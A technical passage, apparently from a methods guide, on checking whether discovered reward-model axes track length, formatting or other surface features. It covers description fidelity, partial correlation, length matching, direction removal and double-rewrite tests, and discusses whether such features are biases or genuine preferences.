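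An axis can still be useful if no description of it passes the test. On Gemma-2B, head_9 ranked 81 of 84 humour pairs correctly, yet "humorous" might fail as a description on ordinary pairs, where neither response is funny and the axis responds to other things. The analyst can leave such a head unnamed and report its correlations with rated attributes. Alternatively, the analyst can train an SAE on the same difference vectors and regress the head's scores on the SAE features that have good descriptions. This might show that the head is mostly a mixture of formatting and refusal, and the regression's R² would show how much of the variance in the head's scores the described features explain.

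Named dimensions may leave out a lot. Wojtowicz and colleagues, who write the names first and then fit directions to them, produced 15 named dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, structure and clarity. These captured 6.2% of the variance in the embeddings, or 14.4% of what the first 15 PCA axes captured. The team calculated this on responses drawn independently from the whole collection, so some of the missing variance may be differences in topic, which largely cancel when both responses answer the same prompt. Capturing less variance also does not always hurt prediction. Ten named dimensions predicted people's choices between films about as well as ten PCA axes did, and they did better on moral dilemmas.

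### A weak match can pass

With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a description can pass with a fidelity of about 0.18. Such a description would account for only 3% of the variance in the feature's activations. If the activations were all equally large and the judge always picked a side, the judge would be right in 59% of pairs. A report should therefore give the fidelity itself, not only the number of features that passed.

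The highest possible fidelity is usually below 1, because the judge picks which response fits better but doesn't rate by how much. If scores on an axis are normally distributed, a judge that always chose the correct side and never answered "neither" would reach a fidelity of √(2/π), or about 0.80. A fidelity of 0.6 is therefore quite good for a PCA axis.

Choosing the best of five candidate descriptions inflates its measured fidelity, just as choosing the best of 100 heads inflates accuracy, so the chosen description needs to be tested again on new pairs. Correcting for all 160 candidates instead of the 32 features would raise the threshold only to about 0.21.

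Even a strong match doesn't show that the algorithm found anything special. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a language model's internal states while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. On an automated test of feature descriptions, these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They had at least 73,728 features each, so the result may not hold for a network with 32. The same control would be easy to run on reward axes by describing 32 random directions, testing the descriptions in the same way and counting how many pass. Wedgwood and colleagues did not include random directions among their five methods, so it isn't clear how PCA's four passing axes compare with the number that random directions would give.

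### Extreme pairs and names that are too broad

The model that writes the description sees only extreme pairs, and a description can fit those much better than the rest. Suppose the scores on an axis have a correlation of 0.4 with formality, both are normally distributed, and the judge always identifies the more formal response. Among pairs that score two standard deviations from zero, the more formal response will be the response the axis favors 81% of the time. Over all pairs the figure is 63%, and at half a standard deviation it is 59%.

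Movva and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing on pairs from the feature's whole range of nonzero values. Wedgwood and colleagues tested each description on 100 pairs with large activations, which should have made passing easier. If the judge always picked a side, a description had to be right on about 67 of the 100 pairs to pass. Most PCA axes still failed, though each had only one description tested. The two tests differ too much to compare the 18 passing SAE features directly with the 22 and 31 in the earlier work.

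A test that leaves out pairs in which a feature is inactive won't show when a description is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. If the test uses only images that activate the neuron, "animal" does as well as "pet", because every pet is an animal. The test shows that "animal" is too broad only if it includes animals that aren't pets, such as a bear or a flamingo.

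The same can happen with a reward axis. Suppose an SAE feature detects numbered lists. It is active in 10% of pairs, always at +1 or −1, and in another 30% the responses differ in some other kind of formatting.

| Description | Fidelity, active pairs only | Fidelity, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered lists | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Formatting of any kind | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Numbered lists of recipes (half the active pairs) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

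*Assumes a judge who applies each description perfectly.*

Testing a description only on active pairs can show that it is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether 18 ways of scoring descriptions detect both errors, using neurons in vision and language models. To imitate a description that is too broad, they took the correct labels and added an equal number of false ones at random. This should lower the correlation score, and on a uniform sample it did for 99.9% of neurons. When half the sample came from the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly, the score fell for only 60%. An analyst should therefore draw test pairs at random from the whole dataset, and add a separate sample of active pairs if the feature is rare. For a PCA axis, a random sample is enough because almost no pair scores exactly zero.

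Adding near misses, prompts that fall just outside the description, makes the test harder still. In *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes both near misses and prompts that fit the description. The description passes only if at least 80% of the fitting prompts activate the feature and at least 80% of the near misses don't. For the feature in the table, a useful near miss would be a pair in which one response has bullet points and neither has numbers.

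### Shared errors and hidden length

In both studies of preference pairs, the describer and the judge came from OpenAI. If the two models misapply a word in the same way, they will agree and fidelity will be high. For example, the describer might label an axis that follows confident tone "factually precise", and the judge might then pick the more confident response when judging precision. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their named dimensions may inherit the biases of the model that labels them.

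A judge from another company helps to some extent. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write and score their descriptions, then had GPT-5.6 Sol score them again without seeing the first scores. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions about a feature's effect on a model's output and on 80.4% of those about how that effect relates to the inputs that activate the feature. Two researchers also rated 40 features, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the automated scores. These results are for language-model features, so an analyst working on reward axes would need a similar check, such as having people label 100 of the 300 pairs.

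People and models can still share a bias, most likely one related to length. Model ratings of verbosity already follow word count closely, so an axis that only tracked word count could have high fidelity under the name "detailed". Names such as "thorough" and "in-depth" carry the same risk, as does "direct" for an axis that tracks brevity.

Fidelity alone can't show whether length describes an axis better than "detailed" does, because it measures only how well one description predicts the axis. The analyst should also test word count on the same 300 pairs. A program can score each pair +1 if response A has more words and −1 if B does, and the analyst can correlate those scores with the axis. If word count correlates at 0.70 and "detailed" at 0.55, length is the better name. If "detailed" has the higher correlation by a similar margin, the axis probably tracks something beyond word count,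 though length may still account for much of that correlation.

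## Testing an axis for length, formatting and other surface causes

Testing an axis for surface features doesn't require raters, because a program can count most of these features. It is harder to tell whether a feature drives the axis or only correlates with something else that does.

### What to count in each response

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured seven patterns: length, lists, bold type, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. An analyst should add headings, refusal phrases and closing questions, and record which model wrote each response and which response the annotator saw first. As with ratings, the analyst measures both responses and takes the difference.

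| Feature | What to record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, and the logarithm of words | The two can give different answers |
| Lists, headings, bold | Number of each, and number per 100 words | Long responses have more of everything |
| Emojis, exclamation marks, links | Number of each | Most pairs have none, so a few pairs decide the result |
| Refusal phrases | 1 if present, otherwise 0 | Phrase lists catch harmless hedges and miss polite deflections |
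| Closing question | 1 if the response ends with one | "Anything else?" is form, but a clarifying question is content |
| Source model | Name of the model | Many datasets don't record it |
| Position | First or second | The file's order may differ from the order on screen |

Texts of 100 and 50 words differ by 50 words, as do texts of 550 and 500. The difference in the natural logarithm of word count is 0.69 for the first pair and 0.10 for the second, which is probably closer to how readers perceive the difference in length.

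The detectors also need to be checked by hand. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports refusals in 72–73% of both the chosen and the rejected responses in HH-RLHF, and concludes that refusing has little effect on choices. That rate seems implausibly high. The detector was probably too broad, in which case the result is weak evidence about refusals. Reading 50 flagged responses would have exposed the problem.

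If the analyst knows which model wrote each response, they can give each model a variable equal to 1 if it wrote only response A, −1 if it wrote only response B, and 0 otherwise. If not, they can use a measure of style instead. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) calculated how probable each response was, per byte of text, under each of ten language models, and subtracted the median for the other models. A high value means that the response is more typical of that model than of the others. The correlations between these values and the scores of five reward models averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4.

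Where a response appears on the screen can't directly affect an axis built from separate embeddings of the two responses, because neither embedding contains that information. It can still affect people's choices, so Movva and colleagues swapped the responses at random. The embeddings do contain the order of content within a response. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions from A to D, they found deviations of 2% to 28% between positions.

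### One feature at a time, then all together

The analyst first correlates the axis with each surface feature, using the same formula as for ratings, and resamples prompts to get confidence intervals. A hundred axes and ten features make 1,000 tests, so the corrections for multiple comparisons apply here too.

Separate correlations don't show how much the features explain together. For that, the analyst runs a regression:

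$$s_i = b_1 f_{i1} + b_2 f_{i2} + \dots + b_p f_{ip} + e_i$$

Here sᵢ is the axis score for pair i, the f's are the differences in surface features, and eᵢ is the part of the score they don't explain. The equation has no constant term because swapping the responses must flip the sign of both sides.

Suppose an axis has a correlation of 0.70 with length and 0.60 with formatting. If the two features were unrelated, they would explain 0.49 + 0.36 = 85% of the variance. But long responses tend to have more formatting. With a correlation of 0.65 between the features,

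$$R^2 = \frac{0.70^2 + 0.60^2 - 2(0.70)(0.60)(0.65)}{1-0.65^2} \approx 0.53$$

Length alone explains 49% of the variance, so formatting adds only four points. The analyst should fit the regression on one set of prompts and calculate R² on another, because even irrelevant features explain some of the variance in the data used for fitting. With 300 pairs, thirty irrelevant features would give an R² of about 10% on that data.

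A high R² on new prompts is strong evidence that the axis mostly follows form, or something closely correlated with form. A low R² is weaker evidence that the axis doesn't follow form, because the regression covers only the features someone thought to count. It would have missed the brackets around rejected responses in LoRe's data, for example.

### Partial correlation

An axis may follow length and still measure helpfulness as well. Partial correlation tests for this by removing from both the axis scores and the ratings whatever a straight-line relationship with length can predict, and then correlating what is left:

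$$r_{sh\cdot\ell} = \frac{r_{sh} - r_{s\ell}\,r_{h\ell}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{s\ell}^2)(1-r_{h\ell}^2)}}$$

The letters s, h and ℓ stand for the axis, helpfulness and length. Take an axis with a correlation of 0.40 with helpfulness and 0.70 with length, and suppose helpfulness has a correlation of 0.50 with length. Then

$$r_{sh\cdot\ell} = \frac{0.40 - 0.70 \times 0.50}{\sqrt{0.51 \times 0.75}} = \frac{0.05}{0.618} \approx 0.08$$

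Length alone would produce a correlation of 0.35 between the axis and helpfulness, so almost no correlation remains after controlling for length. Distinguishing the remaining 0.08 from zero at the usual 5% level takes about 600 independent pairs. HelpSteer2 has more than enough pairs, but even a real correlation of 0.08 would explain less than 1% of the remaining variance.

The result depends heavily on the rated dataset. In HelpSteer2, length has a correlation of 0.08 with helpfulness. If that were also true of the differences within pairs, and the axis still had correlations of 0.40 with helpfulness and 0.70 with length, its partial correlation with helpfulness, controlling for length, would be 0.48. An analyst should therefore repeat the test on ratings from more than one source.

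Even a partial correlation near zero doesn't prove that the axis counts words. Useful detail takes words, so added length may be how a response becomes helpful. In the red wine example, the warning about hot water makes the response both longer and better. Suppose an axis responds only to useful detail, which has a correlation of 0.75 with the axis, 0.94 with length and 0.53 with helpfulness. If nothing else connects the three, multiplying these figures in pairs gives their correlations with one another:

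- axis and length: 0.75 × 0.94 ≈ 0.70
- length and helpfulness: 0.94 × 0.53 ≈ 0.50
- axis and helpfulness: 0.75 × 0.53 ≈ 0.40

These are the three correlations in the example. The partial correlation is 0.08 whether the axis measures useful detail or little more than word count, so no calculation based on these three numbers can separate the two. (Whether a reward should count length at all is a further question.)

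Holding length fixed can also create a relationship that wasn't there. Suppose a response's length is the sum of useful content and padding, which vary independently. Suppose also that the axis measures padding and helpfulness depends only on content. The axis and helpfulness are then unrelated, but their partial correlation with length held fixed is −1, because among responses of the same length, more padding always means less content.

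A linear control for length also misses curved effects. For example, raters may prefer responses of about 300 words, and the axis may score those responses highest. If the lengths in the dataset are spread evenly on both sides of 300, neither the axis scores nor the ratings will correlate with word count, because both fall as much for shorter responses as for longer ones. The control then removes nothing, and the axis appears to measure helpfulness even though it only measures distance from 300 words.

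To allow for a curved relationship between length and the axis score, the analyst transforms each response's length before subtracting one from the other. One way is to sort responses into length bands and give each band its own variable. Squaring the difference in word counts doesn't work, because swapping the two responses changes the sign of the axis score but leaves the square the same.

### Length as a control when predicting choices

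Movva and colleagues used the same kind of control to test whether people's choices follow a feature:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta s + \gamma \ell)$$

Here, s is the feature's activation and ℓ is the difference in word count, both rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. With length held fixed, increasing the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by exp(β). If adding ℓ to the equation shrinks β from a large value to nearly zero, length can account for the feature's link with choices.

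The win-rate effects come from a second version of the regression, which replaces s with 1 if the activation is positive and 0 if it is negative, and leaves out pairs where the feature is inactive. The effect is the average change in A's predicted chance of winning when that variable goes from 0 to 1 and the length difference stays the same. For example, if α is −0.4, β is 0.8 and the responses are equally long, A's chance rises from 40% to 60%, an effect of 20 percentage points.

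Formatting effects remain after controlling for length, so people's apparent preference for formatting isn't just a preference for longer responses. The 19-point advantage for headings, lists and bold type on LMArena was measured with length controlled. In Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 48 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, a generic closing question such as "Anything else?" raised that chance by 8 points.

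But some features that seem to be about length also still matter when word count is held fixed. In the Tulu dataset, giving a short, minimal response lowered the predicted chance of winning by 34 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF a brief reply without explanation lowered it by 28. These features may capture a lack of substance that word count misses, or the effect of length may be curved, with very short responses doing worse than a straight line would predict. Length bands would help decide between these explanations.

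### Length-matched pairs

Matching avoids assumptions about the shape of the relationship with length. The analyst keeps only pairs whose responses are about equally long and measures how strongly the axis correlates with helpfulness in those pairs. If the correlation falls from 0.40 to near zero, the axis provides little information about helpfulness once length is equal.

Like other kinds of matching, matching on length discards most of the data. If length differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150 words, only 8% of pairs will be within 15 words of each other. That would leave about 850 of HelpSteer2's 10,681 pairs, which is enough when matching on one feature, but matching on formatting and source model as well could easily eliminate the rest.

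Movva and colleagues used a simple form of matching to check one result on LMArena, where avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 14 points. Voters there also dislike refusals, so refusals might have caused the effect. The effect persisted when the team added the refusal feature to the regression, and it did not change when they then removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused (8.8% of the dataset).

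In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied what chatbots learn from reward models. They sorted responses into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so nearly all the gain came from longer answers. Gains within bands made up 27% of the total on RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues, and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

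The WebGPT figure depends on fairly few responses, because average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, leaving little overlap. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, length rose only to 120 tokens and the within-band share was 15%. Length still explained most of the gain, but the first estimate was probably too extreme.

Matching pairs by length has the same weakness as partial correlation when longer responses contain more useful content. An axis that correctly detected helpful detail would also agree much less with the ratings on matched pairs, because neither response would have room for more detail than the other.

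### Removing the length direction

Another approach is to take length out of the axis and test what remains. To find a length direction, Fein and colleagues averaged the embeddings of verbose correct answers and subtracted the average for concise correct answers to the same questions. Call this direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed the part of each embedding that lay along p. For an axis w, it is enough to change the weights:

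$$w' = w - (w\cdot p)\,p$$

The analyst then repeats the earlier tests with w′. The correlation of w′ with length should be close to zero, and its correlation with helpfulness shows how much of the original agreement remains.

An axis at right angles to p can still correlate with length. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for length and one for helpfulness, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between them. The axis score is 0.8 × length + 0.6 × helpfulness. Deleting the length coordinate leaves an axis that scores only helpfulness, and that score still has a correlation of 0.5 with length.

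To bring the correlation with length to exactly zero, the analyst multiplies each difference vector by its length difference, averages the results over all pairs, and removes that direction instead. In the example, the direction is (1, 0.5), and removing it leaves scores proportional to 2 × helpfulness − length. These scores have no correlation with length and a correlation of 0.87 with helpfulness. However, the longer of two equally helpful responses now gets the lower score. Forcing the correlation to zero will create this penalty on length in data where good responses tend to be longer.

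Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from five reward models. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, this lowered the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067 for an older model based on DeBERTa. Average accuracy at ranking responses fell only slightly across the models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Although the researchers had fitted the direction only on maths answers, it carried over reasonably well to other kinds of prompt.

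Removing one direction may not be enough, since Fein and colleagues note that smaller or differently trained reward models can encode the same bias along several. To check, the analyst can train a new classifier on what remains of the difference vectors to predict which response is longer. If the classifier succeeds, the analyst removes its direction too and tests again. However, this process can't eliminate a curved relationship with length, and each removal may also remove some useful content.

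### From length bias to overcorrection

Early reward models for chatbots depended heavily on length. Singhal and colleagues found correlations between reward and length of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack Exchange. They also trained chatbots with a reward based only on how close a response's length was to a target, which was somewhat longer than the original responses. On WebGPT, the resulting chatbot beat the original in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for one trained with a real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may favour length, so these results don't prove that people would have been equally satisfied.

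Balancing the training data so that chosen responses were longer as often as they were shorter helped only partly. On WebGPT, the correlation went from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62.

Zhang and colleagues extended the work to formatting. They removed a pattern from responses that contained it and recorded how often each model favoured the original, using 200 pairs per pattern. A model unaffected by the pattern would favour the original 50% of the time.

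| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

*Percentage of comparisons won by the version with the pattern, counting ties as half.*

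With 200 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a score outside 43–57%. FsfairX's score of 15% for emojis shows a strong bias against them, although Zhang and colleagues describe the model as biased towards every pattern except emojis and exclamation marks. ArmoRM likewise penalises links and an affirmative tone. An analyst testing an axis should count effects in both directions.

A small amount of data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues filtered bold type out of a training set, then added pairs in which only the chosen response had it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's score for bold rose from 57.5% to 88%. Any PCA axes from that model's embeddings could reflect the change.

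Developers have since tried to remove these biases, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues found that several of the strongest recent reward models penalise verbosity. These models ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one less often when the correct answer was wordy, whereas the older DeBERTa model did so more often.

*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) built a training dataset by scoring five responses to each prompt, by default with one of the recent models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Across 5,000 prompts, the correlation between reward and length was only 0.31. The longest response got the highest reward 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the highest-scoring response was on average 7.5% longer than the lowest-scoring one. The correlation might be higher on more varied text, since one model wrote all the responses and most were long.

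This model's rewards rise with length even though it penalises verbosity, which is possible if better responses tend to be longer. In the two-number example above, an axis equal to 3 × helpfulness − length would have a correlation of +0.19 with length, yet every word that added nothing would lower the score. The correlation doesn't show this penalty, so testing for it requires changing a response's length without changing its quality.

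### Changing the text

In a rewrite test, the analyst changes one feature of a response and measures how much the axis score changes. Formatting is the easiest feature to change, because a program can delete the markers for bold type or headings without changing the words. Adding a fixed phrase is also easy. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the accuracy of the reward models fell by an average of 22.6%.

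The change in score is easier to interpret in units of the axis's standard deviation over ordinary pairs. Suppose length differences have a standard deviation of 150 words and the axis has a correlation of 0.70 with length. If the score depends linearly on word count itself, adding 150 words of any kind should raise it by about 0.70 standard deviations. If it rises by only 0.05, the axis tracks something that usually comes with length.

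The analyst could add about the same number of words to a response in three ways: repeating points already made, restating the question, and adding relevant detail. An axis that tracks word count will rise by about the same amount for all three versions, whereas an axis for useful detail should rise only for the third.

A program can't write these versions, so the analyst needs a language model, and language models change more than they are asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE*, using film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to rewrite reviews to change whether they began with a vowel. The first letter should hardly affect a reward model's score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos, which raised the scores of the rewritten reviews.

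Their solution is to rewrite twice. If a response lacks the feature, the model adds it and then takes it out again. If the response has the feature, the model removes it and then puts it back. The analyst ignores the original and compares the two rewrites:

$$\text{effect} = s(\text{rewrite with the feature}) - s(\text{rewrite without it})$$

One review with typos scored −7.6. The first rewrite removed the opening vowel and corrected the typos, and it scored −5.6. The second restored the vowel, kept the corrected spelling, and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the experiment, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the team added, while the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of averages both moved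 away from zero as typos increased.

The team also tested how much length affects a sentiment classifier, an effect that should be close to zero. As they made positive reviews increasingly likely to be long, the comparison of averages changed greatly and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed the same.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present.

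The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model asked to lengthen a response may invent examples, while one asked to shorten it may drop a caveat. These changes differ by direction, so they don't cancel. The analyst can look for such changes by counting lists, headings and the other surface features in both rewrites and having someone check a sample for added or lost facts.

Reber and colleagues found that length had much smaller effects on real reward models than the comparison of averages suggested, and they argue that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models was OffsetBias, which its developers had made from FsfairX partly to reduce length bias. The double-rewrite test showed less improvement on length than the simple comparison did, and suggested that OffsetBias might penalise complexity. Zhang and colleagues' scores for the same two models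 show another side effect, an increase in the advantage for lists from 68.5% with FsfairX to 84% with OffsetBias.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60. Reber and colleagues also recommend considering the direction of the change, because adding a feature to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it. For length, the analyst should report both the effect of padding short answers and the effect of trimming long ones.

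### Matched correct, wrong and verbose answers

Rewriting works best when someone can check that quality has stayed the same. Fein and colleagues used school maths problems, where the final answer is right or wrong. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, picked one correct and one incorrect solution, and then had the model make the correct one wordier. The original correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the wordier versions 477.

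A reward model that ignores verbosity should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in the concise and verbose versions. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on the concise version but often ranked the solutions correctly on the verbose one, so most of its apparent skill at maths came from length.

The same three texts give two measurements for a discovered axis:

$$\text{length effect} = s(\text{verbose correct}) - s(\text{concise correct})$$
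$$\text{correctness effect} = s(\text{concise correct}) - s(\text{incorrect})$$

If the average length effect is 0.9 standard deviations and the average correctness effect is 0.1, the analyst shouldn't call the axis "correctness", however well it matches correctness ratings. If the length effect is −0.2 and the correctness effect is 0.8, the axis follows correctness on these problems, with a small penalty for length.

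Adding a verbose incorrect solution as a fourth text would show whether length and correctness interact, which the other three can't. For example, an axis might reward extra explanation when the reasoning is right and penalise it when the reasoning is wrong. The alternative is that the two effects simply add up, much as the double-rewrite method assumes for its unintended changes. Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so they need human ratings. The analyst would have to confirm that raters find the verbose and concise versions equally good before attributing a difference in their axis scores to length.

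## Deciding whether a surface feature is a nuisance or a preference

If the rewrite tests show that an axis rewards length, the analyst still has to decide whether to keep that axis in the reward. The tests can't settle this, because some people want long answers. An axis also isn't trustworthy just because it tracks something that sounds important, such as safety, since people's choices may be closely related to safety and still favour the less safe response.

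*Reward Bias Substitution* defines a feature as spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. The true reward is what people really want from a response. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed. For example, length may look relevant when useful detail isn't a listed feature, and spurious once it is. Preference data alone can't fully identify the spurious features, however much the analyst collects, so the analyst needs other evidence.

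### Biases to remove or tastes to respect

Work on debiasing usually assumes that surface features are errors. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes length bias as high scores for long responses whether or not they help. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly says that preference models may favour lists even when prose would suit the question better. It suggests that the models learn this because structured responses are over-represented among those that annotators chose.

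The best evidence for this position comes from experiments that hold content fixed, such as the formatting and maths tests in the previous section. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead uses real votes, collecting LMArena pairs in which voters preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response. A reward model that picks the longer response in these pairs gives length more weight than the voters did. But the benchmark treats the votes as correct, so it can't show that voters are wrong to like formatting.

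Formatting can also help the reader, which is a good reason to prefer it even though it is a surface feature. Movva and colleagues quote a Community Alignment annotator who was comparing plans for a bike tour and explained that a list made the route easier to read and understand.

Fein and colleagues take a position in between. They want to stop length from changing the reward only when correctness is fixed. This is a sensible goal for maths problems, but it is harder to apply to advice, where there is no answer key and a reader may have good reasons to prefer the shorter of two correct answers.

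Removing a feature can also make a model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward used to train a small chatbot. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem. A flat penalty is a crude way to correct for length, and other methods may do less harm.

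### What people ask for and what they reward

If length were only a bias, people's wishes about length shouldn't predict how much they reward it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this with the PRISM dataset in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. The 1,396 participants first used sliders to show how much they cared about attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then rated 29,347 responses from 1 to 100, with up to four models answering the same prompt.

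The team computed twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were text proxies, each a simple measure meant to stand in for one surveyed attribute. For example, the proxy for safety counted phrases that urge caution. The other five, including length, lists and refusal phrases, matched no attribute in the survey.

Length had the strongest link with ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher on average, after controlling for the other features, the model and the response's position on the screen. The figure was 3.69 for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, −2.14 for refusal language and only 0.05 for caution phrases. In later turns, where both responses came from the same model, the figure for length fell to 1.84.

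These responses were short, with a median of 57 words, and came from models available in late 2023. At that length, extra words often add something useful. We can infer little from this result about whether people would want a 600-word response to be longer.

Participants also rated how well the response they had chosen did on each of the seven attributes. This let the team check whether the text proxies captured what people perceived:

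| Perceived attribute | Text proxy | Link with proxy | Strongest link with any feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | Similarity to self-description | 0.02 | Refusal language, −0.04 |
| Creativity | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 | Lists and headings, 0.06 |
| Fluency | Absence of writing defects | 0.09 | Absence of writing defects, 0.09 |
| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.01 | Length, 0.09 |
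| Multiple viewpoints | Viewpoint phrases | 0.08 | Length, 0.09 |
| Safety | Caution phrases | −0.01 | Absence of writing defects, 0.04 |
| Helpfulness | Similarity to prompt | 0.01 | Lists and headings, 0.07 |

*Standardised associations within each participant, with all twelve features in the model.*

All the links are weak, but for five of the seven attributes, the strongest link is with a feature not mentioned in the survey. An axis could therefore match ratings of factuality partly through length. The raters may have had good reason to favour longer responses, because they were judging whether a response was "factual and informative", and a longer response can contain more information. The proxy would miss this extra information because it measures density.

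Whether people appeared to reward what they say they value also depended on the measure. With text proxies, people who ranked an attribute higher gave its proxy hardly any more weight, with an average increase of 0.09 rating points per standard deviation of importance (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). Chen and colleagues then replaced each proxy with other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the response. In a statistical model that included both measures, the average effect was 0.85 for perceptions and 0.00 for proxies. People who cared most about safety, for example, tended to favour models that others saw as safe. Pairing each priority with the wrong attribute removed the effect. An analyst who had used only word counts and phrase lists would have wrongly concluded that stated priorities have little to do with what people reward.

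Participants' written feedback predicted how much weight they gave to length, but their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably predict it. Participants could write open feedback after each conversation, and the team searched it for requests for shorter or longer answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in net requests for shorter answers lowered the weight on length by 0.78 points, or by 0.68 points when the team counted only requests from earlier conversations. By extrapolation, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would give length a weight of about zero.

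This is good evidence that rewarding length is partly a matter of taste, but it has gaps. The search rules found requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants, and a manual check suggested that the rules caught about a fifth of such requests. The requests also had no detectable link with the weight on length in the same conversation, which is surprising if they reflected what the person had just rewarded.

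### Four discovered features

The features that Movva and colleagues found show why each case needs its own decision.

The 48-point penalty for prose in Community Alignment might suggest that everyone there likes lists. But the dataset identifies its annotators, so the team could estimate how much they differed:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_a s + \gamma \ell), \qquad \beta_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2)$$

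This is the length-controlled regression from the previous section, with a separate weight βₐ for each annotator a. These weights have an average of β and a standard deviation of τ. For prose, β was −0.37 and τ was 0.42, almost twice the τ of any other feature. A normal distribution with these values puts 19% of annotators above zero, close to the team's estimate that 18% prefer prose. For an annotator two standard deviations above the average, βₐ is 0.47, so one standard deviation more prose raises a response's odds of winning by 60%.

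The results from PRISM are similar, which is encouraging because its raters and models were different. On its rating scale, the weight on lists averaged 1.93, with a standard deviation of 1.97 between people. If those weights are normally distributed, about 16% of participants would mark lists down. A single reward would favor lists even for these people. Movva and colleagues instead gave each annotator a personal weight for prose only. With 16 conversations per annotator, this improved AUC on the annotator's other choices by 1.1%.

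The 34-point penalty for sustainability, the earlier example of a nuisance variable, may have arisen because the subject was irrelevant to the prompt. Two of the three published examples fit this explanation. In one, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand. In the other, a beginner asked how to build a website, and the rejected response opened with the environmental impact of web hosting. Such mismatches are likely when a dataset's responses come from a request for diverse values, because a response could take an environmental angle whether or not the question called for one.

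Irrelevance probably explains only part of the effect, and some of it may reflect people's values. A third user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the rejected response named environmental concerns, which is at least an answer to the question. The effect also varied with annotators' politics and country. With an average weight of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22, about 10% of annotators would favour responses that mention sustainability.

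Refusals carried a 31-point penalty on LMArena. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other, which often supplied unsafe content. Refusal is relevant to these prompts, and there is little reason to doubt that the votes reflect what voters wanted. Whether it counts as a nuisance therefore depends on what the reward is for. A developer should keep the feature if the goal is to predict votes, but not if the goal is a safe chatbot.

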